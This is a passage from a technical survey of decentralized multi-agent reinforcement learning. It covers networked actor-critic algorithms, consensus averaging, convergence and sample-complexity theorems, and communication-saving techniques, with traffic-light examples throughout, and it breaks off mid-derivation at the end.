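Kar and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, all the tables converge to the same limit, in which the smallest entry for each state is its optimal value. They assume that every state and action recur forever, that the costs satisfy a condition slightly stronger than finite variance, and that the network is connected on average, so links may be missing in every round.

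This is convergence to the best policy overall, which is more than most later methods offer. It is possible because one controller chooses the joint action and every table has an entry for each joint action in each state. With 20 agents, two actions per agent and 20 states, each table would need about 21 million entries.

### A separate policy for every agent

The 2018 method by Zhang and colleagues uses neither the single controller nor the table. Each agent has its own policy, with parameters θ^i, and its own critic Q(s, a; ω^i), a function with a modest number of parameters ω^i. The agents aim to maximize the long-run average reward.

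The method rests on a policy gradient theorem. The joint policy is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per agent, and only agent i's term depends on θ^i. Agent i can therefore improve its own policy without knowing anyone else's, as long as it knows the team's Q-function:

$$\nabla_{\theta^i}J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s)\,A^i(s,a)\big],\qquad A^i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b,a^{-i})$$

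The subtracted sum is the average of Q over agent i's own actions, with the other agents' actions, a^{−i}, held fixed. It reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged because it doesn't depend on a^i. If light B's critic gives −46 for green on the main road and −54 for green on the side street, and B picks the main road three times out of four, the average is −48. The main road then has an advantage of 2 and the side street has an advantage of −6.

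At each time step the agents do the following:

1. Each agent observes the new state s′ and its own reward r^i, and updates a running average μ^i of its rewards.
2. Each picks its next action, and all of them observe the new joint action a′.
3. Each computes its temporal-difference error, the amount by which the latest reward and the next estimate differ from what its critic predicted: δ^i = r^i − μ^i + Q(s′, a′; ω^i) − Q(s, a; ω^i).
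4. Each moves its critic's parameters in the direction that reduces this error.
5. Each moves its policy parameters a smaller step along its estimate of the gradient above.
6. Each sends its critic's parameters to its neighbours and takes a consensus step on them.

A critic with one parameter shows the effect of the averaging. Suppose all three lights start at ω = 5, the step size is 0.1, and the parameter enters the current prediction with a factor of 1. Each light computes its error using only its own reward. The errors are −6, 0 and 3, so the local updates give 4.4, 5 and 5.3. The consensus step changes these to 4.6, 4.9 and 5.2. Their mean is 4.9, the same value that a central learner with access to all three rewards would reach using the team's average error of −1.

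Zhang and colleagues point out that agents keep their rewards and policies private because they send only critic parameters. This protection is weak if an agent, A, has only one neighbour, B. B has every input to A's consensus step, so it can work out A's critic before and after each local update. The difference reveals A's temporal-difference error, and B can use the sequence of errors to reconstruct A's rewards, up to the starting value of A's running average.

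### Learning the team's reward

A second algorithm in the same paper uses a critic V(s; v) that depends only on the state, so it has fewer inputs and doesn't require the next joint action. With this critic, the team's advantage is the agents' average reward, minus its long-run mean, plus V(s′) − V(s). An agent that used its own reward in this expression would again be pursuing its own interest.

Each agent therefore also learns a function R̄(s, a; λ^i) that predicts the team's average reward. It fits the function to its own rewards by least squares and averages the parameters with its neighbours'. This works because the mean of several values is the number with the smallest total squared distance to them. If the lights receive −8, −4 and −3, their mean reward is −5, which is the team reward. The actor then uses the predicted team reward in place of the agent's own. Agents send their neighbours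 the parameters of V and R̄ and the running average of the reward.

### What the theorems say

For each algorithm, Zhang and colleagues prove one theorem about the critic and one about the actor. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions. Under every policy it can get from any state to any other without a fixed cycle, and every action keeps a positive probability.
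- Rewards are bounded.
- The critic is linear, so that Q(s, a; ω) = ω·φ(s, a) for a fixed list of features φ. No feature is redundant, and no combination of them is constant.
- Each agent's consensus weights sum to 1, and so, on average, do the weights that the others place on it.
- The network is connected on average, and link failures are independent of the rewards, given the past.
- The step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The actor's step size becomes negligible compared with the critic's.
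- Each agent keeps its policy parameters within a bounded set.

In the simulations, the step sizes at time t are t^−0.65 for the critic and t^−0.85 for the actor. The actor's step size is about a sixth of the critic's at t = 10,000 and about a sixteenth at t = 1,000,000.

The critic theorem for the first algorithm covers a fixed joint policy. With probability 1, all agents' critics converge to the same parameters ω_θ, the only solution of

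$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\bar r-J(\theta)+\omega_\theta\cdot\phi(s',a')-\omega_\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)\big)\,\phi(s,a)\Big]=0$$

where r̄ is the team reward and J(θ) its long-run average. This is also the limit for a central learner that receives every reward. For policies that keep changing, the actor theorem states that the policy parameters converge, with probability 1, to stable resting points of an ordinary differential equation, in which each agent's parameters flow along its estimated gradient.

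"Connected on average" here means that the expected squared disagreement between agents shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round. On the line of three lights with Metropolis weights, this disagreement falls to at most 4/9 of its previous value when both links work. If only one link works in each round, chosen at random, the figure is 3/4, so the condition still holds.

In their 2025 survey, Cheruiyot and colleagues instead require the network's links to join all agents within some bounded time. Neither condition implies the other. With random links, C may be cut off for arbitrarily long, so no bound exists. If the two links alternate on a fixed schedule, the bounded-time condition holds, but the 2018 theorem's condition fails because a disagreement between C and the other two doesn't shrink in a round with only the A–B link. Averaging still works on such a schedule, as the example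 with broken links showed, but the proof would need a different argument.

### Why the critics agree and the actors settle

The proof first splits the agents' critics into their average and their disagreement. Each round of averaging shrinks the disagreement by a fixed proportion, and each local update adds an amount proportional to the step size, until the two effects balance. On the three-light line, if every local update pushed A and C apart by d times the step size, the gap between them would settle at 2d times the step size. The gap therefore goes to zero as the step size does.

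The average critic updates using the average of the agents' temporal-difference errors. If the critics are linear, this equals the error that the average critic itself would make with the team reward. The average critic therefore behaves like a central learner plus random noise, and standard results for a single learner apply. This equality fails for neural networks, because averaging the parameters of several networks doesn't average their predictions.

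Finally, the actor changes so slowly that the critic has practically converged for the current policy whenever the actor updates. The shrinking steps also let the noise cancel out over time. The jagged path of the policy parameters then approaches the smooth solution of the differential equation.

### How good is the limit?

At a resting point inside the bounded set, each agent's estimated gradient is zero, which isn't quite the same as a zero gradient of the team's objective. Zhang and colleagues write the difference as

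$$\text{estimated gradient}=\nabla_{\theta^i}J+\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\omega_\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s)\Big]$$

The second term depends on how far the best linear critic is from the true Q-function. If this gap is small, the agents end up close to a local optimum of the team's average reward. If the critic's features are poor, the agents may converge far from any local optimum, and neither more training nor more communication helps. A central learner with the same features has the same problem. The theorems also don't rule out a local optimum much worse than the best joint policy, and they give no convergence rate.

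The assumption that every agent sees the full state and all actions is more restrictive, because the network then only makes up for the hidden rewards. This hardly fits the traffic lights, since a light that could see every queue could work out its teammates' rewards by counting cars and wouldn't need a network. The agents also need to know each joint action immediately, but light A could only learn C's action through its links two steps late.

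The simulations support the theory within these limits. In the first simulation, 20 agents with two actions each learned in a random environment with 20 states. They communicated over changing networks that had a fifth of all possible links. The critic had 10 parameters in the first algorithm and 5 in the second. Both algorithms reached the same average reward as central learners with access to all rewards, but their value estimates converged more slowly, possibly because information takes time to cross the network.

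In the second experiment, ten agents in a square region each had to reach their own landmark without colliding. The critics and actors were small neural networks trained with constant step sizes, so none of the theorems applied. The networked agents still reached nearly the same returns as the central learners, though slightly more slowly. The second algorithm appeared to do better than the first and to vary less between runs.

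*Decentralized Deterministic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Grosnit, Cai and Wynter, 2021) extends the method to continuous actions, such as the length of a green phase, using policies that map each state to one exact action. The actor shifts its action in the direction that raises its critic's estimate. Such policies don't explore by themselves, so in a second version the agents follow a separate, random policy while they learn. This version maximizes the immediate team reward in the states that the random policy visits. An action that raises the reward now but causes a jam later would score well, because the objective leaves out the new policy's effect on later states.

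### Averaging policies instead of critics

Agents can also share and average their policies instead of their critics. In *Distributed off-Policy Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Policy Consensus* (Zhang and Zavlanos, 2019), every agent holds a copy of the whole team's policy, including its teammates' parts. Each agent's critic estimates only that agent's future rewards. The agent updates its copy of the policy to raise those rewards, then takes a consensus step by averaging its copy with its neighbours' copies.

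Suppose one parameter sets how long B stays green. A longer phase would raise A's reward at a rate of 6, lower B's at a rate of 3 and leave C's unchanged. A increases the parameter in its copy, B decreases it in its own, and the average of the three copies rises at a rate of 1, which is the gradient of the team reward. The agents reach a compromise in the policy here, whereas in other methods they reach it in the critic.

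Because all agents act in the same environment, all three lights would have to follow A's copy for a while to test it, then B's, then C's. Zhang and Zavlanos avoid this by having the team act under a fixed policy and using the resulting data to estimate how well each copy would perform. This gives only an approximate gradient, for an objective weighted by the states that the fixed policy visits. They prove that the copies converge to one another if the parameters stay bounded and the network is connected on average.

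If agents averaged joint policies, their messages would also grow with the size of the team. In the 20-agent simulation of Zhang and colleagues, each policy had 5 parameters, so each agent would have to send 100 numbers to each neighbour. Under the first algorithm, agents send only the critic's 10 parameters.

A less demanding option is for each agent to have a policy for only its own actions, and for the team to average these into one common policy. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) describes a class of problems in which sharing a policy should not hurt the team's performance. In these problems, the agents have the same actions and the same kind of local state, and swapping two agents' situations and actions swaps their rewards and changes nothing else. Each agent sees the full state from its own point of view, for example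 with all positions relative to itself.

Robots that spread out to cover a set of landmarks are an example. A single rule, such as "go to the landmark that the others are leaving to you", can send each robot to a different place because each has a different view. Chen and colleagues state a theorem that in such games the best common policy is as good as the best set of separate ones. They also prove that actors and critics converge when agents average both, again assuming linear critics and full observability. In a small test, averaging the actors made learning slightly faster.

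However, their definition allows games in which a common policy earns less than separate policies. Suppose two agents are in identical situations and the team earns 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. This game meets every condition in the definition. Separate policies earn 1, because one agent can always pick the first action and the other the second. Under a common policy, both agents pick the first action with the same probability p, so they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. The theorem holds if no two agents are ever in exactly the same situation, which is a safe assumption for robots at random positions but not for agents on a small grid.

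The loss is much larger if agents have different roles. Chen and colleagues cite a game by Kuba and colleagues in which N agents choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 only if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1. Separate policies earn 1. If all agents choose 1 with the same probability, the best they can do is ½ each, and the expected reward is 1/2^N, or about 0.001 for ten agents. (Chen and colleagues give 1/2^(N−1), which is correct if the opposite assignment also earns 1.)

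Our three traffic lights have different roles too, because cars flow from A to B to C and swapping two lights would change the traffic. Suppose A should turn green with a probability of 88% and C, facing the same queues, with 12%. If each policy is a logistic function of one parameter, those parameters are 2 and −2. Averaging them gives 0, so both lights would turn green half the time. Averaging critics avoids this problem because all three estimate the same team value, even if the lights should act differently.

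### Value propagation

In 2019, Qu, Mannor and colleagues, in *Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, went back to averaging values, this time with neural networks and discounted rewards. They add a small bonus for randomness, with weight λ, to the objective. For a single agent, the optimal value function and policy then satisfy an equation for every state and action. Qu and colleagues carry the equation over to a team:

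$$V(s)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R^i(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s)$$

The agents learn by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Each agent has one reward and one policy term in the equation, so it can work on its own part. It adjusts its policy privately and takes a consensus step on its copies of V and an auxiliary function that corrects for noise in the next state. The equation holds for any action, so the agents can reuse old data from a memory buffer, whereas the 2018 method has to learn from the current policy's data.

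Qu and colleagues prove that the method, with nonlinear critics and policies, converges to a stationary point of the squared difference, and they give a convergence rate. The proof requires smooth function approximators, a fixed set of samples, and a nearly exact solution for the auxiliary function at every step. The joint policy at that stationary point may not be a good one.

The equation has an exact solution for a single agent, but for a team of agents that randomise independently, it has one only if the Q-function is a sum of their separate contributions. For example, two agents might earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. The equation fits this reward with a sum of one term for each agent's action, but no such sum is high when the actions match and low when they differ. If the stored data contain all four combinations of actions equally often, the best fit gives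 every action the same probability. The team then earns ½ on average, although it would earn 1 if both agents always chose the first action.

Value propagation did well on tasks where agents mostly pursue separate goals. Qu and colleagues tested it with 8 and 16 agents that earned 5 points for reaching their own landmark and lost 1 for each collision. It learned much faster than agents that exchanged nothing. It also outperformed a discounted version of the 2018 method, which Qu and colleagues attribute to value propagation's reuse of old data. When each actor observed only its own state and its neighbours' states, value propagation did worse than with the full state, but still better than agents that saw everything and never communicated.

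That last test is closer to the traffic lights than any of the theorems are, because the theorems all assume that agents see the full state. Cheruiyot and colleagues still begin their 2025 account of cooperative decentralised learning with a detailed review of the 2018 algorithms. Newer methods, including those of Varela and colleagues (2025) and Shaik (2026), address agents with a partial view.

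## How many samples and how much communication does learning take?

The convergence theorems for the 2012 and 2018 methods describe where the agents end up after infinitely many steps. Finite-time theorems bound the error after a given number of steps, so they show how much data and communication a team needs to reach a chosen accuracy.

### Samples, rounds and message sizes

A sample is one step of the environment, consisting of a state, the agents' joint action, their rewards and the next state. The whole team collects one sample per step, so traffic lights that act every ten seconds collect 360 samples an hour, however many lights there are. A communication round is one exchange of messages over the links available at that moment. Message size is the number of parameters or bits that an agent sends over a link in one round.

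In the 20-agent simulation from 2018, a fifth of the 190 possible links worked at a time, and each critic had 10 parameters. If every agent sent its critic's parameters over each of its working links, one round moved 760 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes at 32 bits per number. With neural-network critics of 100,000 parameters, a single message would be 400 kilobytes.

Theorems usually give these counts as powers of the permitted error ε. If a count is of order ε^−2, halving the error quadruples the count. The notation leaves out constant factors, which can be very large.

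### How the network's shape matters

The weights of a consensus step form a matrix W, with agent i's weight for agent j in row i and column j. One round of averaging multiplies the vector of the agents' values by W. The largest eigenvalue of W is 1 and corresponds to full agreement, which averaging leaves unchanged. The second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, λ, determines how fast the slowest-fading disagreement shrinks.

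For three traffic lights in a line with Metropolis weights, the eigenvalues are 1, 2/3 and 0, so the gap between lights A and C in the earlier example shrank to 2/3 of its size each round. After m rounds, the disagreement is at most λ^m times its starting size. Cutting it 100-fold takes ln 100 / ln(1/λ) rounds, or roughly 4.6/(1 − λ) if λ is close to 1. We call 1 − λ the spectral gap.

For a line of n agents with the same weights,

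$$\lambda=1-\tfrac23\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi}{n}\right)\approx 1-\frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

so the number of rounds grows with the square of the line's length. The table compares a few networks (the grid uses a weight of 1/5 on every link).

| Network | Links | λ | Rounds to cut disagreement 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 12 |
| Line of 10 | 9 | 0.967 | 139 |
| Line of 100 | 99 | 0.9997 | about 14,000 |
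| 10×10 grid | 180 | 0.980 | 233 |
| 100 agents, every pair linked | 4,950 | 0 | 1 |

The square arises because averaging spreads an excess like a random walk. In each round, an agent in the middle of the line keeps a third of any excess and passes a third to each neighbor, so after m rounds the excess has typically traveled only about √m links.

A network can be well connected without linking every pair of agents. If 128 agents are linked in the pattern of a seven-dimensional cube, with seven links each, they need 17 rounds, while 128 agents in a line need about 23,000.

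Agents on a line could also relay everyone's numbers unchanged. With 100 agents this takes 99 rounds, but the messages grow to hold up to 99 agents' data, and every agent sees all the others' numbers. Averaging keeps messages small but takes many more rounds.

### Finite-time results

Doan, Maguluri and Romberg (2019), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Distributed TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, studied the critic's task alone. The agents follow fixed policies and learn the team's discounted value. At every sample, each agent averages its critic with its neighbours' critics and then corrects the result using its own reward. If the step sizes shrink like 1/√k and the network is fixed and connected, the expected squared error of the value estimates after k steps is at most of order

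$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{\ln k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The network factor, 1/(1 − λ), is 3 for the three lights, 51 for the 10×10 grid and about 3,000 for the line of 100. A constant step size reduces the error faster at first, but leaves some error proportional to the step size. If the agents can tune their step sizes to the problem, the bound on the squared error of the critic's parameters falls like ln k / k.

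The proof assumes that each sample is an independent draw from the long-run distribution of states. This doesn't hold in traffic, where the queues at one step largely determine those at the next. The agents also need one round of communication per sample.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms*, drop the independence assumption, let the policies learn too, and collect samples in batches. One update works as follows:

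1. The agents improve their critics with a series of small batches, averaging parameters with their neighbours after each one.
2. They run a few more consensus steps on the critics without collecting new data.
3. They collect a larger batch for the actors. Each agent disguises its rewards by multiplying them by 1 plus random noise.
4. The agents average the disguised rewards over several rounds, so that each has an estimate of the team reward for every sample in the batch.
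5. Each agent estimates its policy gradient from the batch and takes one step.

Larger batches reduce the error in a gradient estimate. With batches of about 1/ε samples, the team needs only about 1/ε policy updates, and each update takes a number of communication rounds that grows with ln(1/ε). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total is about 1/ε² samples and 1/ε communication rounds.

Batching reduces the number of communication rounds but doesn't similarly reduce the amount of data sent. Step 4 requires a separate team reward for every sample, so each message contains a batch of rewards, and the agents still send on the order of ε^−2 ln(1/ε) reward numbers over each link. Batching therefore helps most when each transmission has a large fixed overhead, such as waking a radio.

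The theorem also requires the environment to restart with probability 1 − γ at each step while the agents collect the actors' data. For γ = 0.99, this means restarting about every 100 steps, which is easy to do in a simulator but impossible on a real road.

In a simulated ring of six agents, each policy update took 65 rounds of communication, whatever the batch size. With larger actor batches, of up to 2,000 samples, the agents reached high rewards in fewer rounds and with fewer samples. The second 2018 algorithm, which exchanges messages after every sample, hardly improved in this test. Its learned model of the team reward had an average relative error of more than 100%.

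In *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Liu and Lu (2022) gave the first finite-time result for the long-run average reward. Their agents keep rewards and actions private and learn from batches. The sample bound matches the best single-agent bound, so in this setting decentralisation doesn't change how the number of samples grows as the target error shrinks.

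*Finite-Time Analysis of Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Luo and Li, 2022) avoids large batches. The actor and critic both update at every sample from one uninterrupted run, with step sizes of the same order, and the agents exchange parameters only occasionally. The drawback is that the bound contains an error proportional to (1 − γ)² that more training doesn't remove.

Three newer papers extend this work. *A Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2025) covers multi-layer neural network critics. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, treat agents whose policies use only their local state and whose critics use data from at most k links away. Xiong and Singh's method (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints*, needs the fewest communication rounds, but its agents use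 a shared data buffer instead of a network.

| Work | Objective, and what ε bounds | Main assumptions | Samples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doan and colleagues | Discounted value of fixed policies; squared value error | Full state, linear critic, independent samples | ε^−2 | ε^−2 |
| Chen, Zhou and colleagues | Discounted team reward; squared gradient | Full state, linear critic, fixed network, restarts | ε^−2 | ε^−1 |
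| Hairi and colleagues | Long-run average reward; squared gradient | Private actions and rewards, batches | ε^−2 | Exchanges once per batch of about ε^−1 samples |
| Luo and Li | Discounted team reward; squared gradient | Full state and all actions, linear critic, fixed network | ε^−2 | ε^(−3/2) |
| *A Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm* | Distance from a stationary point | Neural-network critic | ε^−3 | One per block of local updates |
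| Zhang, Shi and colleagues | Long-run average reward; critic error under fixed policies | Own-state policies, linear critic, influence fades with distance | ε^−2 | k per sample, if data travel link by link |
| Xiong and Singh | Reward in a potential game; Nash gap | Shared buffer, clear best actions | ε^(−11/4) | ε^(−3/4) |

The counts omit logarithmic factors and, where the critic is an approximation, hold only for target errors no smaller than the error the approximation causes. The rows also use different measures of error. A squared gradient of 0.0001 means the policy is close to a stationary point, but does not show how much reward a better joint policy would earn.

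A variant by Chen, Zhou and colleagues bounds the shortfall from the best policy, using about ε^−3 samples and ε^−1 communication rounds. It uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. But the bound includes a term for how poorly a sum of separate contributions from the agents fits the team's advantage. This term can be large when an action is good only in combination with a teammate's. *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2025) extends global guarantees to neural networks. Zhang, Shi and colleagues give a two-agent game in which gradient learning stops at half the best reward, so no such guarantee can hold for every team of agents that randomise independently.

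### Predicting future policies

Agents need fresh data because their policies keep changing. In Xiong and Singh's setting, a shared buffer stores every agent's actions and rewards, and agents can read it only during a communication round. Between rounds they see no rewards, not even their own, so they have to keep improving their policies using old data.

Importance sampling is the usual way to evaluate new policies using data collected under old ones. An agent multiplies each old reward by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policies, divided by their probability under the old ones. The estimate is correct on average, but it becomes extremely noisy as the new policies diverge from the old ones.

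Suppose an agent has ten teammates, each with two actions. When the team collected its data, each teammate chose the first action half the time. Now each chooses it 90% of the time. All ten now choose it together in 35% of cases, but they did so in only one of every 1,024 old samples, so each such sample gets a weight of 357. The estimate therefore depends on a few rare samples, and 1,000 old samples are about as informative as 7 fresh ones. If the old policies had chosen the first action 85% of the time, the 1,000 samples would be about as informative as 820 fresh ones.

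Xiong and Singh therefore predict where the policies are heading and collect data under the predictions, a technique they call base policy prediction. They start with potential games, in which the agents act once and there is no changing state. In these games, whenever one agent alone switches its action, its own reward changes by the same amount as a common function, the potential. A team with a shared reward is a special case, with the reward itself as the potential. The algorithm repeats these steps:

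1. At a communication round, each agent i has an estimate ℓ̂_i of how good each of its actions is against its teammates' current policies.
2. It predicts its policy t′ updates ahead by pretending that this estimate won't change:

$$\tilde\pi_i^{\,t+t'}(a_i)\;\propto\;\pi_i^{t}(a_i)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,t'\,\hat\ell_i(a_i)\big)$$

3. It raises very small probabilities to a minimum of ε divided by the number of its actions. Many of the predicted policies then become identical, so the team has fewer to test.
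4. For each distinct prediction, each agent tries each of its actions about 1/ε² times while its teammates follow their predicted policies.
5. The agents share all these data, and their current policies, in one round.
6. They then make a series of updates without communicating. For each update, they reweight the data collected under the matching prediction. Every agent has all the data and policies, so it can compute its teammates' updates as well as its own.
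7. They start a new round if the estimated value of some action has changed too much, or after about ε^(−1/4) updates in any case.

The algorithm makes 2/ε updates, and each round covers about ε^(−1/4) of them, so it needs about ε^(−3/4) rounds. Each round uses about ε^−2 samples for each action of each agent, so the total is about ε^(−11/4) samples per action per agent. Halving ε multiplies the rounds by about 1.7 and the samples by about 6.7. In Xiong and Singh's comparison, an earlier method by Song and colleagues with the same kind of guarantee needs about ε^−3 rounds and ε^−3 samples.

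The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve much by changing only its own policy. This joint policy may still be bad for the team.

The proof also assumes that, throughout learning, each agent's best action beats its second best by at least Δ, and that the agent keeps a probability of at least c on its best actions. Nobody can check this before the run. These constants have a large effect, because the Nash gap is bounded by

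$$28\,n\,\varepsilon M^2\left(1+\frac{1}{c\Delta}\right)^2$$

where n is the number of agents and M the largest possible reward or potential (at least 1). With three agents, M = 1, c = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, a guaranteed gap of 0.1 requires ε to be about 0.0000027. That means about 15,000 rounds and 2 × 10^15 samples, even with the other constants left out. The theorem is more useful for showing how the method scales than for planning a training run.

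A round here also involves much more data than an exchange between neighbours. With three agents, ten actions each and ε = 0.01, one round delivers about 300,000 samples per predicted policy. Agents with only neighbour links would need many exchanges to give everyone the same data.

### From single decisions to changing states

Xiong and Singh extend the method to Markov cooperative games, in which all agents share one reward, see the full state, and act over H steps. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, it treats the choice of actions as a potential game whose payoff is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the remaining steps, and solves it as above. It adds a bonus to the value of rarely visited states so that the agents explore them. To reduce communication, it recomputes the policies only when the number of visits to some state has doubled.

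The extension needs about

$$\frac{n^{1/4}S^2H^3}{\varepsilon^{3/4}}\ \text{rounds}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{S^2H^5\sum_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^{11/4}\,\Delta}\ \text{samples}$$

where S is the number of states and |A_i| the number of agent i's actions. The powers of ε are the same as before, but S² is prohibitive for large systems. Three traffic lights that distinguish 20 queue lengths each have 8,000 states, so S² is 64 million. The guarantee is again a joint policy that no single agent can improve by much. The permitted gap is itself proportional to n²SH⁴ε, so a large problem also needs a much smaller ε.

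The experiments use far less data than these bounds suggest:

- **A one-step game** with three agents and ten actions each ran for 5,000 episodes. With only 10 communication rounds and five predicted policies per round, the method did as well as a standard learner that used 5,000 rounds. It also beat the two alternatives with 10 rounds, which were ordinary importance sampling and no reweighting.
- **A congestion game** had eight agents, four actions each and two states. Agents read the buffer every 30 of 500 episodes. Base policy prediction earned the most. Without reweighting, learning settled on a worse policy, and ordinary importance sampling became unstable and failed to converge.
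- **Larger simulations** added prediction to MAPPO, a widely used algorithm with centralised training, in two particle-world tasks and three StarCraft battles. With new data only every 100 gradient updates instead of every 10, learning was slower but ended at a comparable level. Plain MAPPO with the same interval failed to converge.

In the StarCraft battles, the long interval began only once the team was winning 30% of its games, so the agents still communicated frequently early in learning. None of the experiments compared the method with other communication-saving algorithms, and each used only four or five random seeds.

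### Several local updates per exchange

Agents on a network can use fewer communication rounds by updating their critics several times between exchanges, but the critics drift apart in the meantime. On the three-light line, where each local update pushed A and C apart by d times the step size, the gap settled at 2d times the step size. If the lights average only after every K updates, the gap settles at 2Kd times the step size.

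The squared disagreement therefore grows with K², and Luo and Li use this to find how large K can safely be. In their analysis, the critic's other errors shrink in proportion to the step size, while the squared disagreement shrinks in proportion to (K × step size)². K can grow to about ε^(−1/2) before disagreement dominates. For ε = 0.0001, the agents would collect on the order of 100 million samples and exchange parameters once every 100 samples, which reduces the number of communication rounds from 100 million to a million.

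A poorly connected network leaves less room for this, because the squared disagreement also grows with 1/(1 − λ)². If we ignore the remaining constants, even with K = 1, a line of 100 agents needs about 10^14 steps before its disagreement is as small as the other errors, while the 10×10 grid needs about 7 million.

Luo and Li tried K = 1, 5, 10 and 20 with five agents that each had to reach their own landmark. Larger values of K made learning slower and less stable for the same number of samples. For the same amount of communication, however, K = 5 overtook K = 1 after about 12,000 exchanges. The agents also averaged their rewards twice at every step, so a larger K reduced only the critic messages.

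That version keeps actions private, but the version that achieves the full saving requires every agent to observe the joint action in order to train a reward model.

### Sending only large changes

In event-triggered communication, an agent sends its parameters only if they have changed by more than a threshold τ since its last message. Otherwise, its neighbours keep using the last values they received. Agents therefore send often while they are learning quickly and stop sending once their parameters have nearly settled.

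With a fixed threshold, the agents may never fully agree. On the three-light line, A and C can each be up to τ away from the value they last sent, so the gap between them can stay as large as 2τ. If the agents instead lower the threshold in proportion to the step size, their disagreement goes to zero, but they send more messages late in training than they would with a fixed threshold.

Xiong and Singh use a trigger of this kind to start a new round, applying it to the estimated values of actions. The trigger becomes stricter the longer the agents go without communicating, and it has a time limit. Their agents can apply it without exchanging messages because they all have the same data. But on a network, an agent can check only its own changes.

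### Rounding the numbers

Quantised messages contain rounded numbers. Using 8 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the data sent by three quarters, but leaves only 256 possible values. If these values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, they are about 0.08 apart.

Rounding to the nearest value can stop the averaging early. If A, B and C hold 3.4, 3 and 2.6 and send whole numbers, all three send 3. They appear to agree, so the gap of 0.8 between A and C remains. In general, this gap can stay as large as the spacing between permitted values. Each agent also has to use its own rounded number when it works out how far to move towards a neighbour, or the mean drifts.

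Random rounding avoids systematic error. An agent with the value 3.4 sends 3 with probability 60% and 4 with probability 40%, so its message is right on average. But this adds noise with a variance of 0.24, which the learner has to average out over more samples.

Agents can instead round the change since their last message. These changes get smaller as the step size falls, so the same 8 bits can cover a narrower range more finely, and the rounding error can shrink too.

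### Lost and late messages

The 2012 and 2018 convergence theorems allow links to fail at random as long as the network is connected on average. The finite-time result by Doan and colleagues also allows links to change, but requires that the links available during every block of B rounds together connect all agents. Purely random failures eventually violate this condition.

For a training run of limited length, a large enough B makes this unlikely. If each of the two links between the three lights works half the time, blocks of 30 rounds have a more than 99.99% chance of satisfying the condition throughout a million rounds. The theorem then holds, but its network factor rises from 3 to about 1,600, which is far too pessimistic. The expected squared disagreement falls to at most 74% of its previous value in each round, compared with 44% when both links always work, so averaging takes less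 than three times as many rounds.

The actor-critic bounds of Chen, Zhou and colleagues and of Luo and Li assume one fixed set of weights, so they don't cover link failures.

A link that fails in only one direction does more harm than one that fails in both. Suppose A, B and C hold 9, 0 and 0. A's message reaches B, but B's message to A is lost, so A keeps its own number. The three now hold 9, 3 and 0, and their mean has risen from 3 to 4. The 2018 theorem still holds if such errors cancel out on average, for example because losses are equally likely in both directions. If B's transmitter is weaker than A's, the errors don't cancel, and the team gives too much weight to A's reward. Event-triggered agents also can't tell whether a message was lost or never sent.

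A constant delay is less harmful. If every message on the three-light line arrives one round late, an update of 1 by any light eventually raises all three numbers by 3/13 instead of 1/3. Learning slows as if the step size were about 30% smaller, but the lights' rewards still count equally. The finite-time proofs by Doan and colleagues, by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, and by Luo and Li don't cover even this case, because their updates use the neighbours' current numbers.

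## How much can an agent ignore about agents far away?

Most of the methods so far assume that every agent sees the full state. In a large network this is impractical even with perfect communication, because the critic's input grows with the number of agents. On a 14×14 grid of traffic lights with only two states and two actions each, a table with one entry for each combination of all the lights' states and actions would need about 10^118 entries. Agents could use far smaller tables if distant agents hardly affected their rewards.

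### Influence travels one link at a time

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, use a model in which agents affect only their neighbours directly. Each agent i has its own state s_i and picks its action from that state alone. Its next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours, a group written N_i:

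$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i\big(s_i'\mid s_{N_i},a_i\big)$$

Each of the n agents has a reward between 0 and r̄ that depends only on its own state and action. In the paper's epidemic example, a person's risk of infection depends on how many neighbours have the disease and on the person's own precautions. The model can also include cases where neighbours' actions matter, such as a traffic light whose queue at the next time step also depends on the actions of neighbouring lights.

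To see how far influence reaches, compare two starting situations that are identical within k links of agent i and differ only beyond that. After one step, agents k links away may differ. After two steps, agents k − 1 links away may differ, and so on. The difference reaches agent i at step k + 1 at the earliest, so its expected rewards up to step k are the same in both situations. After that they differ by at most r̄ per step. If Q_i is the expected discounted sum of agent i's own rewards, then

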